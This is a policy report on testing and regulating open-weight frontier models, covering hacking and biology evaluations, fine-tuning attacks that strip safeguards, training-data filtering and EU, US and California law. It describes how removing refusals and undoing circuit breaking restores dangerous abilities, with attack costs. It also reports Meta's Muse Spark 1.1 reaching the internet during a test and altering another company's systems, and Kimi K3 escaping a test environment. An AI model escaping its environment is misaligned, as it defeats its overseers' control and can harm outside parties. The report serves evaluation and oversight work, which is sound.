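Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard machine holds eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. vLLM estimated that the model needs at least 1,680 gigabytes, including memory for the text it is working on, so one machine is too small. Two machines, with 16 accelerators between them, are enough. At one byte per weight, the weights alone would fill 20 accelerators, so testers would need a third machine.

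Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed to hold a model. According to vLLM, Kimi K3 just fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, but needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips are also enough. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* describes larger set-ups for a single copy of the model, with 32 H200s or 16 GB200s. The extra memory in these set-ups leaves room for longer texts and lets testers run more attempts in parallel.

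Compressing a model further would save money but might weaken it, in which case the test would underestimate the original model's abilities. MXFP4 doesn't raise this concern for Kimi K3, because Moonshot trained the model to work in that format.

A testing body can rent this equipment. At an assumed price of $4 per accelerator per hour, 16 H200s would cost about $10,750 for a week. The testing body would also need engineers who can get a new model working quickly. On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, vLLM could run the model only through a ready-made package that relied on several unfinished components.

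### Cost per test

A single run is cheap. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models through other companies, so it may have paid a different amount for those.

The short tasks showed a similar pattern. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

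ExploitBench can cost much more, because a full set is 123 attempts, three at each of 41 flaws. At Lee and Brumley's average prices, a full set costs about $670 for Kimi K2.6, $3,600 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $25,000 for Mythos Preview. None of these figures includes the cost of the specialists who design the tests, build the networks and check the results.

Low prices help attackers as well. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, someone could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that wouldn't help much if the model kept getting stuck at the same step. A successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on UK AISI's new ranges cost about $42, according to Martin. If failed attempts cost the same, each success on Doing Life would cost about $140, given the model's success rate of three in ten.

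### Biological and chemical tests

Models may also help people make biological or chemical weapons, and testing for this is harder. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, but checking a laboratory procedure requires someone to carry it out or an expert to judge it.

Written tests are the easiest to run. Experts can write questions about planning an experiment or working out why one failed, and compare a model's answers with those of other specialists. AISI found that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and solving problems in the lab. But someone with a good written answer may still lack the practical skill, equipment or materials to use it.

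Some of the most useful test questions depend on classified knowledge. Government specialists may know which steps caused trouble in past weapons programmes, and can check whether a model would help someone get past them. They can't publish these questions, which could help an attacker, or send them to a company's servers. Open weights make this testing easier because an agency can run the model on a secure network with no internet connection. The agency would need staff with security clearance and enough accelerators on that network, at least eight of the newest chips for a model the size of Kimi K3.

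Laboratory studies give the most direct evidence of whether a model helps beginners. Researchers can randomly divide volunteers into two groups, one with access to the model and one with only internet searches, and give both the same practical task. For safety, they choose a task that requires skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, such as growing a harmless microbe. Experts then have to judge how well the results apply to a real weapon.

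These studies also need many participants. If 10% of people succeed with a search engine and 20% with the model, researchers would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting and supervising them can take months, whereas UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking results a week after Kimi K3's launch.

A study that begins when an open model comes out may finish too late to influence its release. A government could start earlier by studying a closed model of similar ability, then use quicker written tests to check whether a new open model has caught up with it.

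## Checking whether safeguards survive modification

A score on ExploitBench or a cyber range measures the model as its developer published it. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so an overseer also has to estimate what the model could do after someone has tried to make it more dangerous.

Further training can remove a model's refusals and add new skills, and a test of the published version can miss both effects. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and gave the model more training in biology, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. An official who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing useful. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks, so its scores understate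 its abilities less, but they still don't measure what further training could add.

A regulator can ask developers to attack their own models before release and report the results. It can also ask them to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before its release.

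OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and has at least a million dollars for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. They first made a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with a web browser, and separately in hacking, using 264 practice challenges from security competitions. Throughout, they used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

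The researchers compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in its safety policy. A model rated "High" could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers also compared the modified model with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download.

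In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

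The extra hacking training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any hacking test. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

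OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model stayed below High in both fields. OpenAI then released the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the others. But the estimate of gpt-oss's absolute ability may be too low, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody added back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also chose the imagined attacker, most of the tests and the threshold, and it had an interest in releasing the model. A regulator would want its own staff to repeat at least part of such a study.

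The hacking result is also a poor guide to newer models. In 2025, gpt-oss lacked the general competence to carry out a long attack, and security training didn't supply it. UK AISI's tests on simulated networks showed that Kimi K3.1 Pro has that competence. Security training might add more to such a model than it did to gpt-oss, so each generation needs a new test.

Few developers have published anything similar. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, whose co-authors include four UK AISI staff, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release. The paper also reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The developers may have done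 more than they reported, but a regulator can't check undocumented work.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Several research groups have tried to make finished models resist tampering. They often report that their safeguards withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But *Open Technical Problems* found that when other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best last for only several hundred training steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text). This is likely because these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it.

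*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to corrupt if its training data never included the dangerous material. The team, from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. They removed documents related to biological weapons from the data for some models and left the data for the others unfiltered.

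The filter first searched for suspicious terms such as "pathogen" and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strict version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data, including a lot of harmless biology. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training, which cut the share deleted at that stage from 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. That share should be smaller for larger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model.

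To measure what the models had learned, the team used a public test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, a flaw that regulators should look out for in other tests. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a format that didn't show the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

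O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards lasted. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model.

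Running 10,000 steps costs very little, though. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 accelerators, which would cost $136 at $4 per accelerator per hour. An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can easily run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the real obstacle. Their attacks used 24,453 documents from a research project that had spent over $200,000 on its data and tests. Material that would help someone build a weapon should be harder to get, and nobody yet knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

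Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring for a model that can search the web and combine many papers. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the passages, but no defence held when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

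It is unclear how well these results apply to frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiments. *Open Technical Problems* lists two relevant unknowns: whether larger models need stricter filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from documents that look harmless.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. OpenAI cut several of the model's biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is much weaker than removing a subject, and the remaining half may well contain most of the same facts.

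### Filtering in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried filtering on a frontier model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published a comparison. It removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept the general coding tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

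Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives more detail. Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as training went on, and traced this to security content in both the text and the practice tasks. To measure the effect of removing it, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choosing on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

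| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised Kimi's score by 48 percentage points and would have raised it by 57 without filtering, so filtering prevented about a sixth of the increase. Percentage points understate the effect near the top of the scale, since the released model failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one (19% against 9.5%). On a scale like CAISI's, where equal steps multiply the odds of success by the same factor, filtering prevented just over a quarter of the increase. By either measure, most of the new hacking ability remained, and UK AISI later found the released model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5.

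One possible reason is that the filtering began only after the original training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training.

Hacking may also be harder than biology to filter out of training data. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, understand how a program uses memory and debug persistently has much of the skill needed to write an exploit. Moonshot's test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model needed fewer memorised facts. *Open Technical Problems* had left open whether filtering can limit an ability so close to useful ones. Moonshot's result suggests that filtering alone won't do much to limit hacking ability, at least when it starts late. Researchers could test how much the timing matters by training small coding models from scratch with and without security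 material.

The 81% score also doesn't show how durable the reduction is, because it was measured before anyone else had trained the model. An attacker could try to train the missing material back in. The unfiltered version gives a rough idea of how the model would then score, so a regulator should plan for about 90% unless a test shows that the reduction lasts.

Moonshot says it aims not to advance the state of the art in hacking with an open release, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under that rule, the permitted level of danger rises every time a developer releases a closed model that is better at hacking. Still, Moonshot published both scores, including the unflattering one, and Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison, which a regulator could easily do.

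### What an inspector would need

An inspector needs records of the training data to check a claim about filtering. The records should show which sources and training stages the developer filtered, what rule it used, how much data it removed and how often the filter made mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering but none gave these details.

Reading a random sample of the remaining documents wouldn't be enough. If an inspector read 3,000 and found nothing dangerous, up to 0.1% of the collection could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. In a collection of 300 million, that could be 300,000 dangerous documents, about 12 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. The inspector should concentrate on documents that the filter flagged and then let through, and search for documents already known to be dangerous. Cryptographic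 methods might one day let a developer prove that it excluded certain data without showing the rest, but they currently need far too much computing for a frontier model.

Inspectors also need to be able to modify a model before its release. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but they used a hosted service, and ordinary hosted services don't let users fine-tune the model. To do that, inspectors need either the weights or permission to train the model on the developer's computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 12 days after the model was announced. That might be long enough to run some attacks but not to collect specialised data for them, so inspectors should have that data ready beforehand. They should also see the filtering plan before training begins, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of training, when fixing it could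 mean starting again.

Fine-tuning a model of this size takes much more equipment than running it. With standard methods, adjusting every weight requires roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, or about 45 terabytes for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would require 318 H200s, which would cost about $30,500 a day at $4 per accelerator per hour. The $1 million budget OpenAI gave its hypothetical attacker would cover about a month. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights are far cheaper, so testers would sensibly start with those.

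The testers have to be skilled, because a failed attack may only mean that they were less skilled than a real attacker. Few public bodies have training software as good as OpenAI's. The developer's engineers could instead do the fine-tuning while inspectors choose the data, set the budget and watch.

Finally, inspectors and developers need to agree on what "durable" means. Researchers variously measure resistance in steps, tokens, computing or effort, which makes their results hard to compare. *Beyond the Binary* warned in 2025 that one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A standard based on the attacker's budget would be easier to apply. It might require the model to score no higher than a named older model on a fixed set of tests, even after a competent team has spent $1 million on computing and data. Testers should run these tests with and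 without reference documents, and check what happens after ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning.

No published result comes close to such a standard. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted attacks using about $136 of computing, less than a seven-thousandth of the budget OpenAI assumed, although each step would cost more on a larger model. The standard would also have to allow for future attacks. Published weights stay the same while attack methods improve and more data becomes available, so a model that passes in 2026 could fail in 2028.

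## Laws that require action before release

The EU and California require developers of the largest AI models to assess or report risks by the time they release them. The US federal government has a voluntary review, which reportedly excludes open-weight models. None of the three requires developers to get official permission before release.

### The EU's steps before publication

The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that wants to publish the weights of a frontier model has to take these steps:

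1. Estimate the training compute before the main training run. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes "systemic risk", meaning that the model is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.
2. Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP or will do so.
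3. Prepare the paperwork. This includes technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.
4. Test the model for systemic risks, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks found. The company must also protect the weights from theft.
5. Appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere.
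6. Publish. Uploading the weights to a site such as Hugging Face counts as placing the model on the market even if the download is free, and the developer is responsible for compliance, not the site.

Steps 2 and 4 apply only to models with systemic risk. Developers who release other models as open source are also exempt from step 5 and the first two documents in step 3. They still need the copyright policy and the data summary, because published weights reveal little about copyright compliance or training data.

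To qualify for this exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires very large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for those with over 700 million monthly users. The licence can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't target particular groups unfairly.

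The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers must meet every obligation even if the model is open-source. A frontier developer therefore has many more obligations if the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that some capable models, such as Kimi K2.5, fall below that threshold. A developer must count the computing it used to generate private training data, including samples it discarded. It can leave out failed experiments and the original training of a larger model whose answers were used to train the new one. A model can therefore gain ability from a larger one while most of the computing behind that ability is not counted.

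The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The extra duties then begin when the Commission informs the developer, which may be after the weights are public.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can use test results to argue that the model isn't among the most capable. It can't use the model's safeguards as an argument, and it has to meet all the duties while the Commission considers its case. Ignoring safeguards in this decision makes sense for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

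Notification could give officials months of warning, because companies reserve computing capacity well before training. But the notice mainly has to state the company's compute estimate and explain the calculation, so officials would still need to find out what the model could do and whether the company planned to publish the weights.

The safety duties apply throughout the model's life. The Commission considers that life to start with the main training run and to include later versions that the same developer builds from the model. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Under the code, signatories must prepare a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, and the duty to protect the model's weights from theft ends once the weights are public.

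### Responsibility for modified models

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't determine or estimate that compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

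Hardly anyone who strips a model's safeguards would use close to a third of its original training compute. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, then attacked them by training on about 300 million more. The attack used about 0.05% of the original compute and would have had to be about 600 times larger to reach a third. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with $1 million for computing, could buy roughly 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a ninth of the fallback limit. This assumes H200 chips that cost $4 per hour each and run at 40% of their top speed.

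The one-third rule is only indicative. What matters is whether the change significantly affected the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, so the European Commission could argue that a modification that used little compute qualified. However, the Commission justifies the rule partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. Developers can easily foresee that someone will remove a published model's refusals, so by the same reasoning they should test for this before release.

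Anyone who exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. For other models, they only have to document their changes and the new training data.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties during their first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

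The European Commission can begin by demanding documents. If these don't settle whether a developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, according to its *Article 92* page. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers demand the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and anything else that the developer's own staff can use. Testers can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record their work. With this access, they could fine-tune a model before publication. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

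The Commission can then ask the developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* page calls these measures requests, but ignoring one can lead to a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The limit is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

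Fining a developer takes time because it gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

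This is the most useful of the powers for open weights, because the Commission can use it before anyone downloads the model. The Commission would have to act quickly, though. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of launching each model, so officials who first learned of such a model at its launch would have little time to find evidence of a breach. They might argue that the developer hadn't done enough to reduce systemic risk, but they would probably need test results to show this.

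### Withdrawing a downloaded model

In September 2026, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could recall a closed model by switching it off.

What these words require is less clear for an open model. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, not for the models inside them. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

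If the same definitions apply to models, a withdrawal order could require a developer to delete its download page and ask other sites to remove their copies. A recall would have to cover copies already on users' machines, which the developer couldn't disable. The developer might also be unable to cancel users' permission to run the model. For example, OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms.

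Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a developer might comply by making a serious attempt. The Commission can fine a company for intentionally or negligently failing to carry out a measure, but a developer that had done everything possible would have a strong defence.

No open-weight model is publicly known to have faced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler did not name the recipients, so they may include developers of open models. The first public test of the rules concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026). On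 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when these aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This approach suits closed models, which a company can change while the discussions continue. Once a model's weights are public, discussions can improve only the developer's later versions. Developers also have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply. Because the Commission counts later versions built on the same training run as the same model, some newer releases may also have until then.

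### The US voluntary review

The US has no comparable federal law. A June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary review of new frontier models that lasts up to 30 days. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, August 2026) reported that open-weight models from American companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, understood the exemption to also cover Chinese open models. Outsiders can't check how far the exemption goes because the framework is not public.

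MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. Some officials wanted the restrictions because they believed the Chinese developers had trained their models on answers from American closed models. MacCarthy also doubts that the review is really voluntary for the companies it covers, because a company that refused might face export controls or another penalty.

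The government can still test open models under the exemption, but the developer sets the schedule. A 30-day review would have given CAISI almost three times as long to test Kimi K3 before its weights came out.

On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president presented this as working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government is due to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

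Neither step appears to have brought open-weight models into the review. The audits might still cover some open releases, since three of the six companies, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, have published weights. The other three are Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. The list doesn't include Moonshot, Z.ai or Amazon, which developed Ergo.

### California's SB 53 and shutdown duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. A developer must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them by the time it makes a new frontier model available. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish and follow a general safety framework too. The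 state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The law makes no exception for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model. But the high threshold probably excludes many open models, as the compute estimates for three recent models suggest:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Above the EU threshold? | Above the SB 53 threshold? |
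|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Amazon Ergo (open) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a guess, as the number of training tokens is unknown) | Possibly | No |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (speculative) | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft, a duty that no longer serves a purpose once a model's weights are public. The law doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required this, but only for copies and modified versions that the developer controlled.

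Congress would have to decide how any federal law, including the proposed FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch Acts, treats copies of a model that the developer doesn't control. If a shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controls, downloaded copies could keep running. If it covered every copy, no developer could comply after publishing weights, so the duty would in effect ban open-weight releases of the models it applied to.

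### The dispute over reviewing open models

MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is a separate business decision that shouldn't excuse a company from reducing a model's risks. His main example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test it less thoroughly on that account. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

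Accidents like these can happen to ordinary businesses that do not want to remove a model's safeguards. Testing the version the developer publishes is useful for assessing this kind of risk, even if criminals will use a different one.

Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. Opponents of review say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model no longer refused to answer, but someone would have to check its answer to know whether it was useful.

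MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too. Customers can fine-tune some of them, and a competitor can train a new model on a closed model's answers without copying its refusals. But customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's computers, where the company can inspect the training data and close the account. Training a new model on a closed model's answers takes far more work than removing the safeguards from a downloaded model.

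Reviewers can remove a model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the release by what the model can do without them. If it is too dangerous, the developer can still keep the weights private. A review that tested only whether the model refuses harmful requests would be of little use against criminals, who can remove the safeguards too.

MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a review, and to enforce the ban through the websites and cloud companies that distribute them. He also wants the US to require any model sold there, open or closed, to pass a review. He thinks this would give China a reason to cooperate on safety, and that the exemption gives up this bargaining power.

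The main industry statement on open weights is Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. They also point out that outsiders can't see when a closed model fails, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

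The letter supports rigorous evaluation and does not directly oppose pre-release review, but its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting for actual damage, the government would act only after the weights had spread. Tests such as ExploitBench can show a danger before release, so the two sides could agree on review if they accepted the results as evidence.

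### Tiered release and a safe harbour

Some proposals fall between banning open weights and letting developers publish whatever they like. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers, in which developers may release a model more openly if they can better show that it is safe. Government testing institutes would set risk thresholds and standard test methods for particular threats. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence supports a specific safety claim. For an open model, the claim might be that the model gives little help with biological weapons even after fine-tuning.

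A developer could first offer a model as a service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if the results at each stage were good enough. This would allow time for tests that need access to the weights. It would also delay the benefits of openness, and any researcher who received a copy could leak it. The biggest obstacle is that a developer that preferred to publish at once would have to follow these stages only if a law or an agreement between countries required it.

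The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that companies using a new safe harbour from antitrust law be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passes an independent risk evaluation. Leading American developers have asked Congress for the safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, such as the theft of their models, without being accused of forming a cartel.

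The proposal is meant to give businesses an alternative to Chinese open models, which many businesses choose partly because American releases are irregular. It would make independent evaluation a normal step before an open release without imposing a general ban. But a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to pass a model on time, so they would need the freedom to delay its release. Foreign developers, and companies that didn't want the antitrust protection, could ignore the arrangement.

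### The First Amendment question

A US law requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid publication in advance or require official permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

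The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled that the code was protected expression and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The panel stressed that it was not ruling all software expressive, and the court later withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code could be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

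Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, because people can't read them and mostly download them to run. But researchers do study weights and share them to communicate their results, and many models exist to produce text. If a court followed *Corley*, a law aimed at what a model can do would face intermediate scrutiny, so the government would have to show that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A law that refused licences to models because of their political answers would face a far stricter test and would probably fail.

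The rules for a lawful licensing system come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The Supreme Court has since relaxed them for permits that don't depend on content, but a careful legislature could still use them as a guide. A licensing law for weights would then need:

- Clear standards. The law could name the dangerous abilities and the tests for them, so that officials couldn't refuse a model simply because they disliked it or its developer.
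- A short deadline. If the agency missed it, the developer could publish.
- A quick court decision. The agency would have to go to court to block a release and prove that the danger justified it.
- A narrow scope. The law would cover only models capable enough to pose a serious risk, and leave ordinary open-weight releases alone.

The short deadline would be the hardest to combine with good testing. An agency might finish hacking tests within 30 days, but it would have to begin laboratory studies well before the developer applied. It might also have to defend a refusal based on classified test questions, which a judge could examine in private.

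The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot, which is based in China, probably couldn't use the First Amendment to challenge a US ban. American users might do so instead, because in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court recognised a right to receive publications from abroad. They could still lose. In January 2025, the Court accepted the government's national security reasons and upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market.

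Congress could avoid most of these problems by requiring tests and reports instead of a licence. Under a law like SB 53, a developer can publish as soon as it has met its reporting duties, so the law imposes no prior restraint. Companies could still object that the reporting duties compel speech, but courts generally give the government more freedom to require factual disclosures than to forbid publication.

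## Export rules for model weights

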